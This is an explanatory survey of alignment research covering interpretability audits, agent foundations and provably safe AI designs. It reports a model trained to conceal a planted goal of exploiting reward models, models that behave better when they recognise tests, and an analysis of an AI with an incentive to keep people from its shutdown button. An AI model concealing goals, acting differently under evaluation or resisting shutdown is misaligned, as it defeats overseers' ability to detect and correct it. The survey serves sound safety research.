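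The explanations are easy to read but often wrong in detail. Given a text about Korean historical records, the system wrongly described it as referring to a particular royal chronicle. The researchers advise trusting broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens. To test faithfulness, they edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

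In July, Anthropic added another method, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the pattern of activity that, averaged over many prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word. If someone asks Claude for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the pattern for "France" appears, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "China" changes the answer to China's currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens detects to the thoughts that people can report, which are a small part of the brain's activity. If the comparison holds, the lens could reveal a plot that a model was thinking through in words, but not a goal that shaped its behaviour without ever becoming reportable.

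Nobody has yet fully interpreted a large model, and doing so is difficult even for tiny ones. AlgZoo is a collection of models, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, that researchers had not managed to interpret when it appeared in January 2026.

### Searching for goals that somebody planted

Researchers can estimate sensitivity by hiding a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was for chocolate in recipes, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to act on the other five, which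 suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder to find a feature for the biases in the invented study. The feature was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations, whatever their subject, but on only one of the same prompts without that formatting. One bias was toward ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But these researchers knew what they were looking for. In a blind version of the exercise, three of four teams identified the goal. Those three had access to the training data, which they could search for suspicious documents. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.

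Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this goal in May 2026, with AI agents as the investigators. The agents could talk to the model and use various combinations of tools. Those with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to any training data, which the authors had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did no better than those without one. The sparse autoencoder, trained only on generic text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model, so an investigator could have checked every feature without finding the goal.

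The experiment also showed how easily an audit can miss something. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the model produced references to reward models. One trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not, although it did produce references to particular biases. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misalignment to come from.

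With only the early data, a plain text search found the documents almost at once, and the interpretability tool gave no benefit. This fits a complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The complaint applies less to a goal that arose by accident, because no documents would describe it. But the agents' success is also less reassuring for such a goal, because the planted goal had a name and a written description that the model had learned, so the tool could put it into familiar words. A goal that nobody had written about might be much harder to recognise.

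### Models that are easier to explain

Another approach is to train models whose computation is simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

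The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

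The researchers then fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. Removing only the circuit ruined its performance. For a different task, they found that the model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute this signal and cause errors. Longer lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

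The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. A part of the model may also do one thing in a chosen task and something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied single weights over the full range of training text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They automated the interpretation with a language model, as they explain in a version of the paper titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

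Size is the greater obstacle. Gao's team could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think sparse models like these are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Commenting on Gao's forum post about the paper, Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. One possible answer is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and use the sparse model as a readable stand-in. The results so far are preliminary.

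### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for interpretability this mature. Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they should. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up that aim over the previous year and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

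Nanda's team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious interpretability work, including its own, had made. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found no sign that their errors would go away. It had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. It now picks a practical problem, tries the simplest method first and measures whether it works.

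The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in some existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it was good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being under evaluation. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

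Gao thinks such methods will eventually stop working, and that nobody will foresee this without understanding why they worked. Gao compares full understanding to a programmer's debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once that scattered clues would leave in place. Full understanding is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the best-known circuit of 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse models do roughly comparable tasks with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

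However, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding the field can devise. Gao sees this as an advantage because it leaves researchers plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also shows how far the field has to go. Gao's proposed next milestone is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Also, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may take over its work, so the experiment can understate what that part did. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues similarly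 that a terabyte of weights may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. But a person might not need to grasp it all at once if software could search a complete explanation for goals. The objection about hidden structure is harder to answer, since the search would have to cover everything.

The pragmatic approach has a weakness in detecting hidden goals. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, if they combined it with other techniques. If a dangerous concept is among the readable 90%, three independent looks would catch it 99.9% of the time. If it is among the other 10%, looking again doesn't help, so the method would still miss one dangerous concept in ten. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when a natural language autoencoder describes a suspicious thought, nobody can trace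 which part of the activation led to the description, and the thought may be invented. Training a model against these detectors could also teach it to hide things from them, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

A slowdown of years would strengthen Gao's case. Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, because very capable AI might arrive by then. The team acknowledges that some of this urgency would not apply to someone confident of having much longer. Even with twenty years, it would still want regular practical tests, because researchers easily fool themselves without them. The two positions are compatible, since a long programme could aim at full understanding and use blind audits along the way to check its progress.

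In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that misaligned models might deceive people without detectable signs as long as nobody knows why the models act as they do. He set a goal for Anthropic of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is less demanding than ruling out hidden goals.

With 2027 a few weeks away, interpretability detects some real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the same tool found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model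 never said so. But Amodei's target of reliable detection requires a known and low rate of misses, and the audits have not established one even for goals that researchers designed and planted themselves.

### Which steps take the time

Finding better units of analysis has taken up much of the field's time. Researchers began with single neurons, moved to the features of sparse autoencoders in 2023 and to transcoders soon after, and are now also trying single weights and descriptions in English. This is a serial step, because nobody can usefully catalogue a model's parts before knowing what counts as a part. Discovering that a unit is the wrong one can also take a long time. Six months after the first exciting results with sparse autoencoders, Nanda's team had still learned little about whether the autoencoders would give a readable account of any activation. Ameisen and colleagues expect better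 methods to replace their transcoders too, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that work on new kinds of sparse autoencoder was continuing in June.

Scaling a method up is more a matter of money and chips. Researchers must train a new transcoder for each model they study, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku needed up to 30 million features. Several laboratories have replicated and extended circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results. The open-source library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) has run on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the most capable models are much larger.

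AI agents help most with labelling and tracing, which many workers can do at once. When an attribution graph works, a trained person needs an hour or two to understand it, and longer to confirm the result. Gao's team spent about a day on each sparse circuit. If a large model contained a million such circuits (an invented figure), people would need about 4,000 working years to explain them at that rate, while ten thousand AI agents spending an hour on each would finish in just over four days. Somebody would still have to work out how the circuits combine and whether they cover everything the model does.

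There is less evidence that agents can find better units of analysis. In the 2026 experiments, agents labelled weights and audited models using methods that people had designed. They also made their own mistakes, such as searching the wrong part of the training data. If AI systems become good at this kind of conceptual work, the step that now takes years could take much less time.

New kinds of model also keep making the task harder. An attribution graph explains one token, but today's models may produce many thousands of tokens of reasoning and use outside tools before they finish a task, and a plan could be spread across all of those steps. A pause would keep models unchanged long enough for researchers to study one thoroughly. But Plan A allows restarts with new architectures, and after each one researchers would have to find out which of their methods still worked.

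## Agent foundations: a theory of goal-directed minds

Researchers need to know what a goal looks like inside a neural network before they can find a hidden one, and nobody knows this yet. Researchers in agent foundations are trying to work it out through theory. They want definitions of agents, goals and beliefs that would fit a bacterium, a person or a superintelligence, and theorems about what happens to an agent's goals as it learns, rewrites itself and builds successors.

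In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Jeremy Gillen compares AI with other kinds of engineering. Most engineers have theories that let them reason precisely about conditions nobody has observed, as when they calculate how a new bridge will behave in a storm. AI developers have no such theory, and the first superintelligence will put them in conditions nobody has observed.

### Agents that are part of their world

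The textbook theory of rational choice puts the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The agent receives observations, considers every way the world might be, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, works this way. It weighs every environment a computer could simulate, which takes infinite computing power, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

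A real AI is smaller than the world around it, runs on hardware it could damage, and may meet copies of itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, named this situation embedded agency in 2018 and described how the textbook theory fails in it.

Even a trivial choice, such as whether to take a $5 note or a $10 note, becomes difficult for an agent that knows its own program. The agent considers the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing". In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so this statement is true if the agent takes the $5. Some agents designed to act on whatever they can prove will find a proof of this statement and therefore take the $5, which makes the statement true.

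An agent that builds a successor would like to prove that the successor will act only when the action is safe. If the successor reasons in the same formal system, the agent has to trust that everything the system proves is true. But Gödel showed that no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove even its own consistency. So each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before, or trust its successor without a proof.

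Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, has been just as hard to define. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues considered an AI with a shutdown button. If finishing its task is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down on request is worth 3, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If the values are reversed, it gains by getting somebody to press it. Making the two equal removes both motives, but then the AI has no reason to repair a broken button or build one into its successors.

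John Wentworth, an independent researcher, at first ignored corrigibility because it seemed to be a grab-bag of wishes, but *The Plan − 2022 Update* explains a partial change of mind. On a second look, Wentworth thought MIRI had shown only that a few hacks didn't work. Yudkowsky had also suggested that corrigibility might have a simple core: the way an AI would want a second AI to behave if the first knew it would make mistakes in building the second. Wentworth called this a better starting point for a definition than a list of wishes, but remained unsure whether corrigibility is a single thing.

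### Concepts that two minds must share

Two minds can make the same predictions using quite different concepts. This can make it hard to give an AI a goal, because the AI may have no concept that matches the words used to state it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when a concept is certain to carry over from one mind to the other.

Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate parts of a tank of gas. Each explains the connection between them by a latent variable, something not directly observed, such as temperature. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

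- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, one part of the gas says nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature comes close to meeting both. Their main theorem says that if one latent Λ mediates and another latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Λ is the only channel between X₁ and X₂, so anything that both of them reveal must have passed through it. When the conditions hold only approximately, with errors ε(med) and ε(red), the theorem becomes

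H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(med) + 2 ε(red)

For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Let Λ′ be whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so knowing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

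So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also mediates. Only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If "tree" is a natural latent, an AI that predicts trees as we do and fully explains how their parts go together must already have the information in our concept. This is encouraging for interpretability, but we still wouldn't know where in the network the information is or whether the AI treats it as a unit. Natural latents also don't always exist, and there may be too many of them. Adragna points out that every subset of a collection of dogs has something in common, so it's unclear which of these latents we should expect an AI to learn. A commenter on Wentworth's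 2025 update doubted that the theory would cover the concepts that matter most for alignment, because "love" and "humour" may depend on having a human kind of mind.

### Planning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy, who also comes from the MIRI tradition, wants theorems like those of computational learning theory, which state how well a learner will do under given assumptions. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An embedded agent can't have such a hypothesis, because the true description of the world includes the agent and is too big to fit inside it.

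Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, lets a hypothesis be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a convex set C of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

π* = argmax over π of ( min over μ in C of E[U | π, μ] )

Suppose every second bit in a stream is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated to model. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" contains all the distributions that fit this rule, whatever they imply about the other bits. An agent can learn the rule and benefit from it without modelling the rest.

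The same method handles predictors, which matter because an AI may meet other AIs that can run its program. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel put both possible predictions in the set and assign an infinite reward to any case in which the prediction is wrong, so an agent that looks only at the worst case ignores those cases.

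| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the closed box and gets $1 million, whereas a textbook agent that treats the contents as already settled takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Kosoy's long-term goal is a definition of agency precise enough for an AI to identify its user as one of the programs running in the physical world, infer what that program is trying to achieve, and help. The theory is still some way from this. Its guarantees don't cover the training of large neural networks, and an agent that plans for the worst case may be far too cautious when its hypotheses leave much uncertain. The original version of the theory for physical worlds also didn't allow an agent to count the running of a program as bad in itself, even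 if the program amounted to somebody suffering.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is looking for a way to produce heuristic explanations, which would fall between testing and proof. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and nobody knows how to prove much about a network with billions of weights. A heuristic explanation would use the network's structure to estimate its behavior, and the estimate could change when somebody points out more structure.

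Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. Treating n and n + 2 as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln n)² that both are prime, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The estimate is very accurate once it is corrected for known relationships, such as n + 2 being odd whenever n is. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called the starting assumption the presumption of independence. It sets E[XY] equal to E[X] E[Y] unless there is a known reason why X and Y are related.

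A safety example is a model that does something catastrophic when two internal conditions hold together, each of which holds on one input in 10,000. Presuming the conditions are independent gives an estimate of one catastrophe in 100 million inputs, too rare for ordinary testing to find. If somebody notices that the same unusual phrase triggers both conditions, the estimate rises to as much as one in 10,000. ARC would also like to explain why a model behaves well on ordinary inputs, and raise an alarm when the model's behaviour looks normal but the usual explanation doesn't account for it. No person would have to understand the explanation, so it could be as long as the network itself.

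All this assumes that suitable explanations exist. ARC stated part of this assumption as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would send about a thousand of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. A circuit that sends none of them there would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. According to the conjecture, an efficient checker, given a short hint, could recognise every such circuit while rejecting nearly all random ones.

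In practice, ARC still works mostly on very small networks, such as those in AlgZoo, which it released.

### Resolution's mixture of theory and experiment

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. It brought together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with the rest depending on hiring and computing needs. That is a large sum for a field that has mostly had only a few people working in it at a time.

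Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers need to study the problems of superintelligence before it exists. AI companies do this by experimenting on their strongest models. Resolution wants to add mathematical models of superintelligent systems and small experiments designed to reproduce a particular obstacle that would otherwise appear only later.

One such obstacle came out of work that Irving started at OpenAI on debate, a training method in which two AIs argue and a less capable judge picks the winner. Beth Barnes tested it with people arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, because the honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes had found and fixed several earlier flaws in the rules, but this one had no fix. The problem is easy to state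 mathematically once someone has noticed it, and Irving thinks any method in which AIs help supervise stronger AIs could run into it. Experiments with today's models wouldn't reveal it, because their reasoning in a debate stops being coherent after a couple of turns.

Resolution hopes to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour as unlikely as developers want, given enough training and data. The proof would rely on simplifying assumptions, and Resolution would then try to bring actual training closer to them. It doesn't expect to prove the result for neural networks. A proof that a method fails would also be useful, and according to Reed (2026) it could justify slowing down.

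Gillen's agent foundations team, which includes Demski and Garrabrant, is continuing MIRI's line of research, with projects on concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. Gillen writes that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and Irving expects it in two to three years. Gillen ranks delaying superintelligence above technical research.

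### How long its researchers expect to need

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth put the chance of solving alignment before dangerous AI arrived at better than even, and then thought such AI was 10 to 15 years away. The plan was to sort out the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values. Wentworth expected the field to go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a shared roadmap and set of tools within about five years. If time ran short, building something from whatever theory existed by then would take 18 to 24 months.

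The 2022 update disclosed a more detailed private estimate of eight years, three for the central theory and five to make it work in practice, and said the first year had gone to schedule. By *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth had largely given up on the field-wide roadmap, put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, and estimated that the project needed to go three to four times faster to be on track. If being on track meant finishing in the ten or so years that Wentworth then thought most likely, the existing pace implied 30 to 40 years. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as wide open.

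Other estimates from the field have also been short. Orthogonal, a European non-profit, expected at its launch to make significant progress in "months to years". *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* set a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 for a robust solution. These researchers planned to finish before superintelligence, so anyone who thought the work would take thirty years had good reason to work on something else.

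MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then from 2017 put more into an engineering-heavy programme, which Soares wrote in 2020 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) explains its later turn to policy by its doubt that alignment research could succeed in time and by the public taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. In a 2023 poll, its researchers' median guess was nine years to artificial general intelligence. The decision was therefore mainly about how little time MIRI expected to have, and it doesn't show that MIRI thought theory was the wrong approach. One person at MIRI dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best and that it should hire more people for experiments.

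### Whether the field can go faster

Agent foundations arguably can't be hurried because its problems are not yet well posed. Wentworth asks whether a bacterium has goals, what sort of mathematical object human values are, and what it means for one agent to try to help another. Nobody could check a proposed answer, because nobody has said precisely what would count as one. More workers don't help much at this stage, because they can iterate towards a measurable target, but if the measure is wrong they will only get better at the wrong thing. Wentworth's example is that no amount of work on how far gliders fly would get anybody to the moon.

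Wentworth's experience partly supports this. A computational experiment takes a few days or weeks, far less than a round of theory, so most of the time is spent waiting for ideas. But Wentworth estimates that working with Lorell made the research about three times faster. Soares, by contrast, had tried and failed to get several research leaders to pursue one direction. The difference may just be that Wentworth found the right colleague, but the speedup suggests that conceptual work is not always best done alone.

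Critics think the field is also slow because it has too little contact with real AI systems. Resolution itself says that no existing theory group has yet changed how developers build the largest models. Wentworth and Lorell tried to make such contact in late 2023 by spending three to four months building an image editor around natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped it would let users make natural changes, such as moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they now consider the project a major mistake.

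A commenter on the 2025 update compared the researchers' method to what Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle, which was jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another commenter thought natural latents clarified some toy cases. But they thought a theory of concepts would need thousands of contributions of that size, much as there is no single formula for a strong economy. If the second commenter is right, many people could divide the work, so extra labour would help after all.

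Wentworth replies that engineering works best where a theory has already narrowed the options, and he worries more that findings about current networks won't hold for future ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of being too abstract, but a theory should still work on at least some network. Barnes's debates are a better example to follow. They exposed an obstacle that the theory of debate had missed, and they needed only a few people and some physics problems, not a frontier model.

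### What AI mathematics has shown so far

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Slow human progress on a precisely stated problem is therefore no longer much evidence that the problem will take decades more.

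AI sometimes succeeds by departing from a field's usual methods. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that experts working on one of Paul Erdős's problems had all started with the same standard moves. A language model instead used a formula well known in neighbouring areas that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Soares expected such fresh approaches to come mainly from a new generation of researchers.

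But people had already stated all these problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely enough that mathematicians could recognise a proof 167 years later. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the best human researchers' judgement about what to prove. In a February 2026 roundup, Anthropic described a similar division of labour in one physics result, where humans identified the problem and the model simplified and generalised.

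AI has made at least one advance in agent foundations, on a question about natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell had two versions of the redundancy condition. The strict, deterministic version requires each observable to reveal the latent exactly. The looser, stochastic version requires only that after seeing one observable, you learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Suppose the air temperature affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If the two change at about the same temperature, then once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, although you still don't know it exactly. The temperature therefore fits the looser version. A coarser variable, whether the temperature is above or below the point of change, meets the strict one.

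Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a looser latent exists, a strict one exists with comparable error. They offered a bounty, worked on the problem for most of four months, and in August 2025 published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof had a faulty step that they couldn't repair. A year later, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell had a new, computer-checked proof, which allowed the error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Other people, also using AI, soon got the factor below 7 and showed that the best possible value is above 2.

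AI solved this problem, which the field's own specialists had been stuck on. But humans had chosen both definitions and the conjecture, and one contributor doubted that the result mattered much to the wider programme. In the discussion afterwards, someone proposed a stronger version of the theorem. Claude found a counterexample and suggested a different strengthening that might be true, which was the closest AI came to choosing what to prove.

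The first version of the new proof was also so ugly that Lorell declined to write it out in prose. That may not matter to an engineer who only needs the theorem, but the 2025 update predicts that human understanding will remain the bottleneck even when AI does much of the work, because somebody has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. Mathematicians disagree about how much people learn from such proofs. Physics World quotes one who dismisses some of the work as slop and another who hopes to translate computer-checked proofs back into sketches that people can follow.

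Fast proofs could still speed up the choice of definitions. Researchers judge a definition partly by the theorems it makes possible, and Wentworth and Lorell had to wait months to learn whether they could drop the looser version of their definition. If AI answered such questions in a day, researchers could try and discard many more definitions in a year. Work on corrigibility should benefit in the same way once somebody proposes a definition, since an AI could look for situations in which that definition fails.

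A theorem can't show that a definition of "goal" picks out the goals of an actual AI, though, and in 2022 Wentworth estimated that the work would take eight years, with more of that time spent on practice than on theory. If AI made only the theoretical work ten times faster, the total would fall to 5.3 years; if it made only the practical work ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.5. AI agents are already good at building software, so a second image editor might take days instead of months. But the first one's failure didn't show what was wrong with the theory, and building the next one faster would not by itself change that.

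## AI designs that can be proved safe

Agent foundations has not yet produced a definition of a goal that fits a neural network, so nobody can prove that an AI has the right goals. It may be easier to prove that its actions are safe, whatever its goals are. Engineers have done something similar for some aircraft controllers. They write down what the controller must never do, describe mathematically how the aircraft responds, and prove that the forbidden events can't happen. This is formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification, usually with a computer checking every step.

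*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this to advanced AI. Its 17 authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think testing alone can't give enough confidence, because testers can always miss a failure that somebody else will find. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped engineers bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

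### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a bound on the probability that it won't.

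In the formal version, the world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may know, for example, that a driver could brake or turn, but not how likely each is. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of distributions for the same reason. The specification ψ gives each pair of a policy π and a world model m a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this score, and the developers use the AI only if the result is in a permitted range, such as above 0.999999.

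Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options:

| Part | A weak version | A middling version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that nobody can read | A cause-and-effect model that experts have fully audited | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
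| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proof, or a sound upper bound on the chance of failure |

### A car that keeps its distance

Automated driving is one of the paper's examples, and a simplified case shows how the parts work together. Two cars are travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A neural network drives the rear car and picks a new action every half second.

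The specification is that the rear car never touches the car in front. According to the world model, the driver in front may do anything at all but can't brake harder than 8 m/s², and the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s². Before each action, the verifier works out the worst case, in which the car in front starts braking as hard as it can while the rear car carries out the proposed action for half a second and only then brakes. If the network proposes to hold its speed, the gap must be at least

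30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) − 30² / (2 × 8) = 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres

The three terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, its braking distance, and the braking distance of the car in front. If the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the same calculation gives a required gap of 39.1 metres. With a gap of 36 metres, the verifier lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. When the verifier rejects an action, a simple backup controller brakes. This is always safe, because the verifier approved the previous action only after checking that the car could brake next.

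This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works. Even if the network were unreadable or scheming to cause a crash, the verifier would still block any action that risked hitting the car in front. This is the main attraction of the approach, since a scheming network can pass behavioural tests and current interpretability methods might miss the scheming.

The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 71.25 metres, but the verifier would still approve gaps of 34 metres, each with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks whether the world still fits the model, and a backup system that takes over when it doesn't.

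They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property that someone has proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that drives for an hour a day takes about 2.6 million half-second steps in a year. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, the proof guarantees only a 7% chance of a year without hitting the car in front. The true chance is probably much better, because most errors in the model won't lead to a collision. For the proof to guarantee a 99% chance, the model could be wrong at most about once in 260 million steps.

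### From "don't hit the car" to "do no harm"

A car can obey the rule about the car in front and still hit a cyclist. Engineers can add rules for cyclists, pedestrians and side roads. A long list of such rules might cover collisions well enough, but it wouldn't cover harm in general.

Suppose a passenger is having a heart attack. The car keeps its proper distance, reaches the hospital five minutes later than a reckless driver would have, and the passenger dies. To decide whether the car caused harm, Dalrymple and colleagues would start from a definition with two conditions:

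1. The outcome is worse than some default outcome.
2. The action caused it, in the sense that a different action would have led to a better outcome.

The second condition holds here. The first depends on which default someone chooses. If the default is that the passenger arrives in time, the car caused harm by driving safely. If the default is what usually happens to people who have heart attacks on motorways, it may not have. The world model, which previously contained two cars, must now contain the passenger's heart, a hospital and the traffic on the way there. The paper describes the definition as a starting point, and implementing it in a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

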